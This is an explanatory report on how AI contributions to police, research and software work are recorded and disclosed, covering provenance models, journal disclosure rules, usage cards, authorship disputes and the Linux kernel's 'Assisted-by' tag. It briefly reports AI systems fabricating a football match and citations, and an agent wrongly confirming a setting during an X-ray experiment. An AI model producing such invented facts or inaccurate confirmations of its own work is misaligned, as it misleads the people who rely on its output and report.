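# Records of how AI systems contributed to scientific, legal, engineering and software work

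## What a record of AI involvement contains and who uses it

People use AI systems to help produce research papers, police reports, court filings, engineering calculations and software, but readers can seldom tell from the finished work what the system contributed. Records of AI involvement are the statements, labels, logs and saved drafts that let someone find out later. They range from one sentence at the end of a journal article to a complete transcript of a person's prompts and the model's responses. Auditors, courts, regulators, employers and investigators all consult these records, but they need different information from them.

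### A briefing that cited a match nobody played

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, the force responsible for Birmingham in England, sent a written briefing to the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on the safety of public events. The group had to consider whether to admit visiting supporters to a November match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The briefing referred to Maccabi's last match in Britain as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

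The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes how MPs needed two hearings and a letter to learn where the sentence came from. On 1 December the Chief Constable, Craig Guildford, attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January 2026 he told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. Six days later he wrote to say that the source was Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them. By the second hearing, others in the force already knew about Copilot's role but had not told him.

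The invented match was easier to spot than the briefing's other errors. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), listed eight inaccuracies, which had different origins. One was a claim that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. Guildford called that number a "professional assumption", but the Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. Another claim, about supporters with military links, combined several sources. The MPs also saw confidential evidence that some of the Amsterdam claims began with a Copilot query. The wording of the briefing did not reveal these different origins. Nobody could check the claims against the force's video call with the Dutch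 police either, because nobody recorded the call and the officer who attended it threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

Fortune (2026) reported on an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Topaz, who leads a healthcare AI team at Columbia, and his colleagues found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 of the papers, or roughly one paper in 800. Topaz began the audit after an AI tool added an invented source to his own work without his noticing. Auditors can establish that a reference does not exist, but they cannot tell from the published paper which tool or person put it there.

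### The terms, and where the practice comes from

The police briefing is a *work product*, meaning a finished item that others rely on. A *process record* is any record of how people made a work product, such as the officer's discarded notes. A *disclosure statement* is a short text in which the people responsible state whether and how they used AI. Guildford's letter was in effect a disclosure statement, though it came very late. A *session log*, or transcript, is the stored sequence of prompts, model outputs, tool calls (the searches or commands that a model issues) and tool results from one period of AI use. *Attribution* is a record of which person or AI system produced a given part of the work product. *Provenance*, a broader term, is the recorded chain from the work product back to the sources, steps and actors that produced it.

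Most of these record-keeping practices are older than AI. Scientists have long kept dated laboratory notebooks, partly so that they could later prove what they did and when. Programmers use version control, which preserves each earlier state of the code. Firms in regulated industries such as drug manufacturing keep audit trails, which are time-ordered records of who did what to a document or data item. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document on a machine learning model's capabilities, limitations and recommended uses. A model card describes the model, not its individual outputs, so one for Copilot would not have helped with the West Ham sentence.

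### Three uses

To check whether people did the work properly, an auditor needs a rule to measure the work against and enough of the record to see whether people followed it. Cooke had such a rule because the force had a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, and he found that some of the briefing's material had never passed through it. For AI-assisted research, *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum record: the model's name and version, its settings, the prompts and interaction logs, the outputs, and traces of human editing that separate what the model produced from what the authors decided to keep. The paper criticizes ordinary disclosure because a reader who learns only that a language model helped with "language editing" cannot check it.

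Holding people accountable requires knowing who decided, who approved, and what they knew at the time. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member over the ban. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. A senior officer who led the drafting allegedly failed to ensure its accuracy, and Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. A perfect transcript of the Copilot search would settle only the allegation against the staff member, because it would contain the question and the answer but not what more senior people read before they approved the document. Settling the other allegations requires a record of approvals,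 with names, times and the version each person saw.

Someone investigating an incident wants to know the order of events and the reason for each step. The advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October, eight days before it received the written briefing of 24 October, which the IOPC describes as having "underpinned" the ban. Cooke found that the force's spoken briefing on the 16th contained none of the inaccuracies he lists, so the invented match cannot have reached the group through that briefing before its first decision. It may still have helped the ban survive when the group reconsidered it on the 24th. A letter of 10 October containing some of the other errors did reach the group's chair before the first decision. Cooke also infers that the errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. Notes made at the time might have confirmed this or ruled it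 out, but for several key documents the force gave his inspectors none.

### A common model of provenance

Many systems keep provenance in their own formats. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model into which people can translate these formats. The model has three basic elements. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a printed book or an idea. An *activity* occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An *agent* bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or what another agent does. People, organisations and running software can all be agents. In AI, the word usually refers more narrowly to an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, to complete a task.

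Suppose that a researcher asks a model to plot a file of temperature readings, and a supervisor approves the figure. The data file and the figure are entities, the model call and the approval are activities, and the model, the researcher and the supervisor are agents. The main relations are these:

| PROV relation | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|
| used(model_call, data_file) | The model call took the data file as input. |
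| wasGeneratedBy(figure, model_call) | The call produced the figure. |
| wasDerivedFrom(figure, data_file) | The readings in the file shaped the figure. |
| wasAssociatedWith(model_call, model) | The model had a role in the call. |
| actedOnBehalfOf(model, researcher) | The researcher delegated the plotting and keeps some responsibility for it. |
| wasAttributedTo(figure, researcher) | The record ascribes the figure to the researcher. |
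| used(approval, figure) | The supervisor's approval concerned this figure. |
| wasAssociatedWith(approval, supervisor) | The supervisor gave the approval. |

A seventh core relation, wasInformedBy, links two activities when one uses something the other made. It links the approval to the model call, for example, because the approval uses the call's output.

The third row of the table does not follow from the first two. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never applies it. The painter used the paint and produced a picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. A model can likewise receive a data file and return a plausible chart whose points are not in the file. A log entry showing that the file was in the model's input is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence that the chart is based on the data. Somebody has to compare the chart with the file, and PROV does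 not specify how.

Because an entity has fixed aspects, a revised figure counts as a new entity, and the supervisor's approval of the old one does not apply to it. People identify versions by commits and hashes. A *commit* is one saved change in a version-control system such as Git, with an author, a date and a message. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data; if someone alters a single reading in the file, the fingerprint changes. On a sample card summarising an AI-assisted literature review, Binkyte and colleagues print a hash of the whole bundle of inputs. Anyone who later holds the bundle can then confirm that it is the same one, though a matching hash is no evidence that the contents are true. Log-keepers can also chain hashes, so that each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry before it.

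W3C's own example of an audit uses the same pieces. W3C's rules require a publication request before any working draft goes online. A record for auditors would link each version of a draft to its request and to the policy in force, so an auditor could follow the links to find any version without a request. PROV also lets a set of provenance statements be an entity with its own author and date. Readers can then check who wrote the record and how long after the event, which mattered as much in the Birmingham case as what the record contained.

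### Captured, recollected and guessed

Where no record exists, readers can try to infer AI involvement from the text itself. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which people identified AI-generated text with close to chance accuracy, particularly people who seldom use such tools. Binkyte and colleagues call detection methods inherently error-prone and worry that these methods push authors to hide their use of AI. Even a detector that never erred could show only whether a paragraph was machine-written, not which sources were available to the model or whether anyone checked the result.

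The other fallback is to ask the people involved, and Zindulka and colleagues tested how well that works. They had 184 participants propose five short ideas for each of eight problems and write a sentence about each idea, with a chatbot's help for some of the ideas and some of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 from problems they had never worked on, and had to say where each idea and each sentence had come from. Memory was worst for mixed work. Compared with items that were human throughout, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower when the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the person supplied the idea and the AI wrote the sentence. Accuracy falls by a smaller percentage than the odds do. If people were right nine times in ten about their wholly unaided work (a number chosen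 only for illustration), a 95% cut in the odds would leave them right about three times in ten. Participants also overestimated their accuracy.

An author may well remember a paper written over months better than one-sentence answers to set problems. But professional writing is usually mixed work, and the delay is often longer than a week. Zindulka and colleagues point out that journals may demand disclosure for manuscripts drafted before the rule existed, and that courts may ask about a filing months later. Many disclosure statements, however honest, are therefore written from memory. Guildford's answers were weaker still because he was passing on what others had told him.

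A captured record is one that software or a person makes during the work. Work with a generative model needs this kind of record because the same prompt can give a different answer the next time, so running the model again may not recover a lost output. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept every message between one scientist and a team of AI agents, and among the agents themselves, through more than 50 active hours of experiments at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source. Once, the lead agent confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was set to 0.01 mm. The scientist noticed on a plot that the measured positions still sat on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent then corrected the code. Nobody could tell from the final code alone who had caught the fault, or that a check had already missed it.

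The transcripts are also relevant to assigning credit. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, yet proposed about a fifth of the ideas and made about a third of the decisions. Luthra and colleagues argue that existing provenance systems mostly record what ran and in what state, and leave the reasoning behind a decision less explicit. They cite Kalinin and colleagues, who tried to reconstruct decisions in microscope experiments from the instrument's event records and could not fully recover the reasons.

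The complete transcript was so long that Luthra and colleagues used an AI model to pick out the proposals, decisions and corrections and link them into chains. A human annotator checked samples of these chains and confirmed between 62% and 86% of those checked, accepting a chain only if every link and every credit in it was correct.

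## Disclosure statements and AI usage cards in research papers

Most journals ask authors only for a short disclosure statement, and few ask for anything like a transcript. Several groups have proposed longer forms with fixed fields, partly so that readers can compare papers.

### What journals and societies require

Most highly cited journals now require authors to disclose their use of AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all from the top quartile of a standard citation ranking. In January 2025, 3,556 of these journals let authors write with AI if they declared it, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without a declaration. By October, nearly 800 more required a declaration, bringing the share to about 85%. In most of them the statement goes in the paper itself, usually in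 the methods section, just before the references or in the acknowledgements. A few collect it in a cover letter or submission form, which readers normally cannot see.

The rules hardly differ on responsibility. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises publishers, holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Most publishers follow that position, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computer science society that publishes journals, requires every named author to be an identifiable human, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and to take full responsibility for everything in the paper.

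How much detail authors must give varies much more. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) compares the main policies. The robotics society of the IEEE, an engineering association, wants authors to name the system, identify the sections that contain generated text and explain the level of use. Springer Nature treats AI copy editing separately from generative work. CNPq, Brazil's national research council, issued a policy in March 2026 that covers every phase of the research and requires researchers to state which tool they used and for what purpose. A researcher who asks a model for hypotheses but writes every sentence unaided would have to declare this to CNPq, but a rule about generated text would not require it.

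In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) ask mathematicians to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers. It should cover language models, proof assistants (programs that check formal proofs) and other mathematical software. The working group left the section's exact form open because it expects the form to evolve. The group holds that responsibility for correct arguments and for complete and accurate citations remains "exclusively with the human authors". Models often return ideas without their sources, so authors should search for the sources and say so in the paper if they cannot find them. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

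*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) includes a declaration of AI use written without a prescribed form. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, states that he wrote most of the paper himself. He used AI tools to generate the tables and figures, which he then revised, and to correct grammar, rephrase sentences and help him find references. He adds that the tools helped him learn some of the computer science background, which many authors would not think to mention. He does not name the tools or their versions, or identify the sentences they rephrased.

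### Formats with fixed fields

"We used AI" can mean very different things. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of AI involvement in research: no AI, a chatbot that answers questions, an editor plugin that drafts text or code, an agent that carries out one task at a time, and an agent that follows a research plan and runs its own experiments. In one case, an agent at the highest level worked for more than 20 hours without intervention. A structured disclosure form is meant to show which level applies to a paper.

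The AI Usage Card is one such form. Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and a free online generator now produces it. University of Göttingen's *What Are AI Usage Cards?* describes its four sections:

- **Project details** lists the authors and their affiliations, the tools, the exact model versions, and whether the authors used a website, a programming interface or a model on their own machines.
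- **Methodology and experiments** covers AI use inside the research, such as proposing hypotheses, labelling data or writing analysis code. Authors also explain here how they tested the outputs and whether they rejected any.
- **Writing and presentation** covers drafting, translation, grammar, figures and slides, again with the checks the authors made.
- **Ethics and limitations** records what could have gone wrong, for example invented facts or confidential data sent to an outside company, and what the authors did about it.

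A usage card describes a whole project. Xexéo's faceted model can describe a single paragraph. An author gives the paragraph a score on each of several scales, which Xexéo calls facets:

| Facet | Levels, from 0 upwards |
|---|---|
| Form (F): how far editing changed an existing text | none; spelling; grammar; local style; restructuring of the whole |
| Generation (G): how the text came into being | human only; autocomplete; short prompt; detailed prompt; conversation; multi-step pipeline |
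| Evaluation (E): who checked it | nobody; software only; a human, in part; a human, in full; several stages or independent checkers |
| Intent (I): why the author used AI | none or unspecified; correction; transforming existing text; new text; ideas and argument |
| Control (C): who directed the work | human; AI within narrow limits; human guiding AI; mostly AI, with human approval; largely autonomous |
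| Traceability (T): whether anyone can reconstruct the process | no record; informal notes; some prompts; full logs and drafts; independently verifiable record |

Form, generation and evaluation make up the core model, and the other three facets are optional because each one adds work. Xexéo scores his own article F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T2. He produced it through a long conversation with an AI system, which also helped with the ideas and the overall structure. He guided the conversation, reviewed the whole text and kept a partial record. A single label such as "AI-generated" or "human-reviewed" would have left out either his review or the system's help with the ideas. Xexéo concedes that if authors cannot reliably tell neighbouring levels apart, the scores will look more rigorous than they are. Before adopting the scores, a journal would need to find out whether two people score the same paragraph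 alike.

Neither format requires authors to name the person who did the checking; E3 means only that a human reviewed the full text. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), a position paper for a machine learning conference in July, proposes a standard that would specify which human is responsible for verifying each AI contribution. Authors would also declare which kinds of work involved AI: suggesting hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing data, generating code, reviewing literature or helping with the writing. For each agent, they would give the model name and version, the access point and date of access, the system prompt (the standing instructions it worked under), the configuration, and the sampling parameters, which control how much its answers vary. The date matters because companies sometimes change the model behind an access point without telling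 anyone.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes "human-AI interaction cards" for mathematics, along with standard levels for how autonomously a result was produced and how novel it is. Feng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an agent called Aletheia that generates, checks and revises proofs. Its work ranged from a paper on constants called eigenweights, produced without human intervention, to a collaboration with mathematicians on bounds for systems of interacting particles. The group also published all its prompts and model outputs, which outsiders can compare with its account of who did what.

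It makes sense to rate autonomy separately from novelty. In January 2026 another system, GPT-5.2 Pro, produced proofs for several problems from Paul Erdős's collection. Liu notes that one of them had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A machine may solve such a problem with little help and still add nothing new. These ratings mainly affect credit in mathematics, where experts can check a proof without knowing who found it, but in an experimental science the process also affects whether the result is believable.

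### A completed card for an invented paper

Suppose that two researchers, Rao and Berg, publish a study of whether white roofs reduced emergency calls during heatwaves in three towns. They complete a usage card, shown here slightly condensed:

| Section of the card | What Rao and Berg write | What a reader still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Project details | We used Model M, version of 14 May 2026, through its website from June to August. | Whether they used other tools as well |
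| Methodology: literature | The model suggested which of 1,200 abstracts to include. We both checked every suggestion. | How carefully they checked, and how often they overruled the model |
| Methodology: analysis | The model wrote the regression code. Rao tested it on artificial data with a known answer. | How many versions of the regression Rao ran on the real data before choosing this one |
| Writing and presentation | The model drafted the discussion in conversation with Berg, who revised it and checked every reference. | Which explanations of the result came from the model |
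| Ethics and limitations | We gave the model column names and artificial rows, but no real call records. | Whether anyone pasted in a real record |

The card is still useful because it shows reviewers where to look. They can check that the references exist and, if the authors publish their code and data, rerun the regression. The analysis row is the most worrying, because someone who tries twenty regressions and reports the best one can make a chance pattern look like an effect. The paper could then mislead even if everything on the card were true. Mo cites an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two automated research systems, which found this kind of selection and three other faults, including leakage of test data into training. The faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to find them, which is one argument for submitting full logs with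 a paper.

Suppose also that Berg kept none of the conversation about the discussion section. On Xexéo's scales, that section would score G4 for generation, E3 for evaluation and T0 for traceability. The T0 is the most informative score for an auditor because it means nobody can now find out which explanations came from the model.

The timing of the card also matters. If Rao and Berg complete it in September, they are describing conversations from June. In an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people misremembered mixed human and AI work after a week. The University of Göttingen offers templates that put the card in the same files as the manuscript so that teams keep it up to date.

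### The dispute over credit

All these formats rely on a paper's human authors to complete them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about the distances between points in a plane, and the technical paper listed only "OpenAI" as author. The blog Computational Complexity named the staff who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI then asked the blog not to single them out, because the whole company had achieved the result.

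OpenAI defended the practice in August, when it released ten more results from an unreleased model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship of an entirely AI-generated proof would misrepresent both the system's contribution and what human intellectual work is. Staff helped prepare the manuscripts, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

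The Leiden Declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans, favouring a system in which specific people take credit for a result and answer for its errors. It also argues that AI can obscure the collective human labour behind a result, since models learn from published mathematics and often fail to cite it. The mathematician Michael Harris, a member of the working group, defended this position against OpenAI. In *Quick clarification on authorship*, Harris (2026) concedes that the position is a political choice and does not follow from the concept of an author. He quotes another of the declaration's authors, who called OpenAI's approach clever because the company would "take all responsibility and no credit".

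Harris also observes that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish in an ACM journal. If the model produced the whole argument, the staff who checked it may not have made the substantial intellectual contribution that ACM requires, and the paper would then have no eligible author. Under the declaration, a mathematician could sign the paper and state in the disclosure section that a model had found the proof. This would answer the charge of misrepresentation, at least for people who read that section, but every citation of the proof would still carry a human name even though no human devised it.

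OpenAI's offer to take responsibility was soon tested. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, again credited only to "OpenAI". About half were unverified at the time, according to Liu. The company withdrew three for errors in less than 24 hours, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, and it revised fourteen within days. So a corporate author can correct the record quickly, but the byline does not show who checked which manuscript, information that Mo's standard would supply.

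Neither side's rule for bylines establishes where a model's ideas came from. Liu reports that after the August release, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. Resolving that would require knowing what material the model had been exposed to. The blog post *A Modest Proposal* says that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, formed to advise OpenAI, has called on companies to release details of how they achieve such results.

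One position between these two is to give the AI system an identity that papers can cite without making it an author. Xexéo treats AI systems as "referenceable tools", and Mo's agent specification contains most of what such a reference would need. This approach suits public models better than unreleased ones, because outsiders can't examine an internal version of a model. One reader of Harris's post would go further and list the AI as a co-author, with its human co-authors carrying all the responsibility. A Stanford conference for AI agents in science already requires authors to list an AI as first author. Bachman, in a newsletter post also called *The Leiden Declaration*, thinks mathematicians should develop new expectations for attribution and new ways to recognise human contributions instead of trying to preserve their existing culture.

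### How often authors disclose

Very few authors make the statements that journals require. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or about one in a thousand. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. To estimate actual use, they statistically compared word patterns across large groups of papers. Estimated use in the first quarter of 2025 was about 40 times disclosed use, which implies that around 17% of papers had AI help with writing.

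The gap is probably real, since measurement errors would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 40, but the ratio is rough. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they would have missed statements placed just before the references or in a cover letter, as some journals ask. Their method for detecting AI text cannot distinguish polished grammar from generated paragraphs, and some journals may not require authors to declare polishing. It can also mistake formulaic technical prose, or the writing of non-native speakers, for AI text. The full-text sample overrepresented open-access publishers, whose papers are easier to download and showed more AI use.

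He and Bu also compared journals with and without AI policies, using 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. Estimated AI use grew at about the same rate in both groups. This doesn't count much against the policies, since most aim to make AI use visible rather than reduce it, but there is little sign that they make it more visible either. Two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy. About 70% of all the journals had one, so that share is roughly what one would expect if policies made no difference. He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect papers already in preparation.

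If 17.2% of papers involved AI and 0.43% of all papers disclosed it, about 16.8% of the papers with no disclosure would still have involved AI. A reader therefore learns almost nothing from the absence of a statement.

### What disclosure costs the author

Some authors may not know the rules or may be unsure what counts as use. He and Bu suggest that others fear editors and reviewers will doubt their originality or examine their work more harshly. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, supports that fear with thirteen experiments in which participants had less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in people who did not. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. The experiments concerned people such as professors, supervisors and analysts in their everyday work, so the size of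 the effect in peer review is uncertain.

Given these findings, an author who cares only about reputation does better to keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below *d*/*e*, where *d* is the loss of trust from disclosing and *e* is the larger loss from being exposed. If disclosure loses half as much trust as exposure, for example, silence is the better choice unless the author expects at least a 50% chance of being caught. Detection tools are too unreliable to make exposure that likely. A voluntary scheme therefore tends to draw statements from the most scrupulous authors, who then lose trust for disclosing. Most of the journals in He and Bu's study formally require disclosure, but a requirement that nobody enforces has much the same effect.

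Journals could reduce the penalty by requiring a statement from everyone, including authors who used no AI. Making a statement would then carry no stigma in itself, just as authors with no conflicts of interest still fill in the form. An author who wanted to hide AI use would have to write something false instead of leaving a section out, which is a bigger step and easier to punish. Journals could also ask for less. Resnik and Hosseini, whose work Xexéo discusses, would require disclosure only when the use was intentional, significant and relevant to judging the paper. Better forms may help too. Xexéo cites an evaluation in which a form called DAISY made disclosures more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable.

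None of these changes makes a false statement easier to catch. An editor who doubted Rao and Berg's card would need to check it against a record that software made while they worked, and Mo notes that no major journal requires authors to submit one.

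## Commit labels that mark AI-assisted code

Software projects already keep the kind of record that journals lack. Git stores a message with each commit, and many AI coding tools add a line to it that names the tool, so nobody has to remember months later whether an agent helped. But the line appears only if the tool's settings allow it, and anyone who handles the change before it becomes permanent can delete the line.

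### How a trailer works

A *trailer* is a line at the end of a commit message that consists of a keyword, a colon and a value. This invented message has three of them:

```
usb: release the device when the user unplugs it

The driver kept a reference to the device after a disconnect,
so the kernel never freed the memory.

Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Tom Weiss <tom@example.org>
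```

Trailers have a fixed form, so anyone with a copy of the repository can list every commit that has a particular one. Git does not check whether a trailer is true, but it does make later tampering visible. A commit's hash covers its message, so deleting a trailer from an old commit changes the hash of that commit and of every commit built on top of it.

Ana Ruiz uses "Signed-off-by" to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that she wrote the code or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's licence. Tom Weiss, the maintainer who accepts changes to this part of the project, adds his own sign-off when he passes the change on, but neither sign-off means that the code works.

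"Co-authored-by" names someone else who helped to write the change, but carries no certification. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses this trailer to name Claude as a co-author, a status that COPE and most journals refuse to give an AI system. "Assisted-by" records that a tool helped, without calling the tool an author. All three trailers apply to the whole commit, so a reader who wants to know which lines came from a model needs one of the line-level tools.

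### The Linux kernel's policy

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has an unusually explicit policy on AI. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merged it on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*. As first issued, the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding "Signed-off-by", because only a human can legally certify where code came from. The person who submits a patch (a proposed change, usually sent by email) must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the kernel's licence, sign off, and take full responsibility.

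The policy also called for an "Assisted-by" tag (kernel developers' term for a trailer) giving the agent's name and the model version. Its example was "Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", in which coccinelle and sparse are programs that search code for patterns of error. Contributors were not supposed to list ordinary tools such as compilers and editors.

Few contributors seem to have noticed the rule at first. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote a patch, *docs*, that added a short mention of the rule to the kernel's main guide for contributors, hoping more people would see it.

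### The dispute of July 2026

In the kernel mailing list thread *coding-assistants*, Christian Brauner (2026) proposed on 1 July 2026 to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner, who maintains parts of the kernel, complained that the project's history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies, and he could not see what anyone gained from knowing which model was used. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether because he thought most people outside the core group ignored the rule anyway.

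Corbet (2026) replied in the same thread with two reasons for the tag that he remembered from earlier discussions. Developers could find the commits a particular model might have tainted if a court ruling on copyright went against it, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw. He would not guess whether either search would be useful. He agreed that a rule everybody ignores is worse than useless, and reported that 706 commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, had the tag.

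That is far more disclosure than He and Bu found in journals, but nobody knows how many of the other 95% involved a model. If, for illustration, the real share were 50%, a search for one model's commits would find about a tenth of them. In a second thread, *Documentation*, Corbet (2026) thought that many people did not know the rule. When he asked documentation contributors where their work had come from, they tended to apologise and add the tag from then on.

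Ignorance was not the only cause. In February Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, had sent in a patch with the tag "Assisted-by: gkh_clanker_2000", a name he made up. In *nfc*, the thread about that patch, Jakub Kicinski (2026) replied that such names could not help anyone study problems with AI tools across the kernel. He also said that he and other developers used too many AI tools for tags to capture, and that the tools changed too quickly. He asked whether he could strip the tags when he applied Kroah-Hartman's patches. By July Kicinski had added a pattern for removing the tags to his Git hooks, the scripts that Git runs automatically at set points.

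A maintainer can remove the tag without leaving a trace in the repository. The patch arrives as an email, and the script deletes the tag before the commit exists, so there is no earlier hash to compare. The original email still has the tag. If the commit message includes the email's identifier, as Brauner's own patch does, an auditor can find the email in the public archive, but they can't find the tag by searching the repository alone.

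On 2 July Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, proposed removing the requirement. Jori Koolstra's reply (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes Layton's reasons: compliance was patchy, the tags advertised proprietary products, and nobody had made clear why the project wanted the information. Kroah-Hartman, writing as Greg KH (2026) in the same thread, objected. He said he needed the tag to decide how to review a patch, because he evaluates patches differently if a model helped to write them. He also said he had no interest in statistics and did not care about the wording.

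The two sides wanted the tag for different people. Kroah-Hartman needs it only until he has reviewed the patch, so a note in the email would do almost as well. Corbet's two searches might happen years later, so the permanent history has to contain the information and name the model. Brauner asked why the tag should end up in the Git log if it mainly helps reviewers. He proposed dropping the kernel-wide rule and letting each subsystem (a separately maintained part of the kernel) set its own.

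Other projects keep AI disclosure out of the commit history. Laurent Pinchart (2026), in *coding-assistants*, pointed to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of computers. It requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list AI as a co-author or add an "Assisted-by" trailer. Pinchart wanted the information in the email's cover letter or in the part of a patch that Git discards. The systemd project, whose policy Brauner had introduced, treats AI like any other tool and bars contributors from crediting it in any way that suggests ownership. Lorenzo Stoakes answered that a standard tag is easier to see and search for than a paragraph of prose.

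Several developers thought the tag left out the most useful fact, which is what the model did. Boris Burkov (2026), in *Documentation*, listed seven levels of help. At the top, a model writes the whole patch from one request. Lower down, it writes code that a person checks line by line, explores designs, debugs a problem, or reviews a patch that a person wrote. At the bottom, a developer learns something from the AI summary above search results. Burkov used the tag only for the top two levels, because he feared that tagging design, debugging and review would put it on almost every patch. The policy set no threshold. David Hildenbrand (2026) complained in the same thread that he could not tell how someone had used a model even when the tag was present, and that when it was missing he could not tell whether they had used one at all.

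Two suggestions would have fixed this. A draft by Hildenbrand required the tag only when AI had generated significant portions of the code, comments or description, and asked for a few words on how AI was used. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026), in *coding-assistants*, showed that an agent can fill in such details itself, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", but he did not ask for this to be included in the immediate change.

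The narrower proposal won. On 22 July Layton, who had wanted to remove the tag, endorsed Brauner's shorter version. Corbet posted it for a final round of comments the same day, though he was nervous about setting policy without a clear consensus. He also asked whether the change would persuade maintainers to stop stripping the tags. By September a copy of the Linux kernel documentation in a developer's source tree had the new wording, "Assisted-by: LLM", with no place for the model's name.

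A developer can therefore no longer use the tag for either of the searches Corbet described. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable. Kroah-Hartman knew of companies that do not let their developers name the model, and Theodore Tso, quoted in *Documentation* (Carvalho Chehab, 2026), noted that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public. The searches would have been very incomplete anyway at 5% coverage.

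The September text also adds a procedure for AI assistants that find bugs, which may help reviewers more than the tag does. The assistant must try to reproduce the bug, test its own fix, and state what it could not build or test. It must never send anything itself, so a person has to read the result first.

### Counting commits that have labels

Most projects have no such policy, and researchers who want to know how much code agents write have to look for whatever traces the tools leave. In a census published in June 2026, Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four types of trace. The examples below come from their snapshot of December 2024:

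| Type of trace | Example | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| A: the agent commits from its own bot account | OpenHands | 7,972 commits |
| B: the commit message contains the tool's text | Replit | 385,668 commits |
| C: the developer's author name ends with the tool's name | Aider | 25,215 commits by 355 developers |
| D: the repository contains the tool's configuration file, but almost no commits mention the tool | GitHub Copilot | 92,276 projects |

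A search for only one type of trace can miss nearly all AI-assisted commits. In a later snapshot, from October 2025, Claude Code's bot account had made 28,154 commits. When Khosravani and Mockus added commits whose messages named Claude as co-author or contained the tool's signature, the total rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many. This total is a lower bound because it excludes commits that had no trace, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

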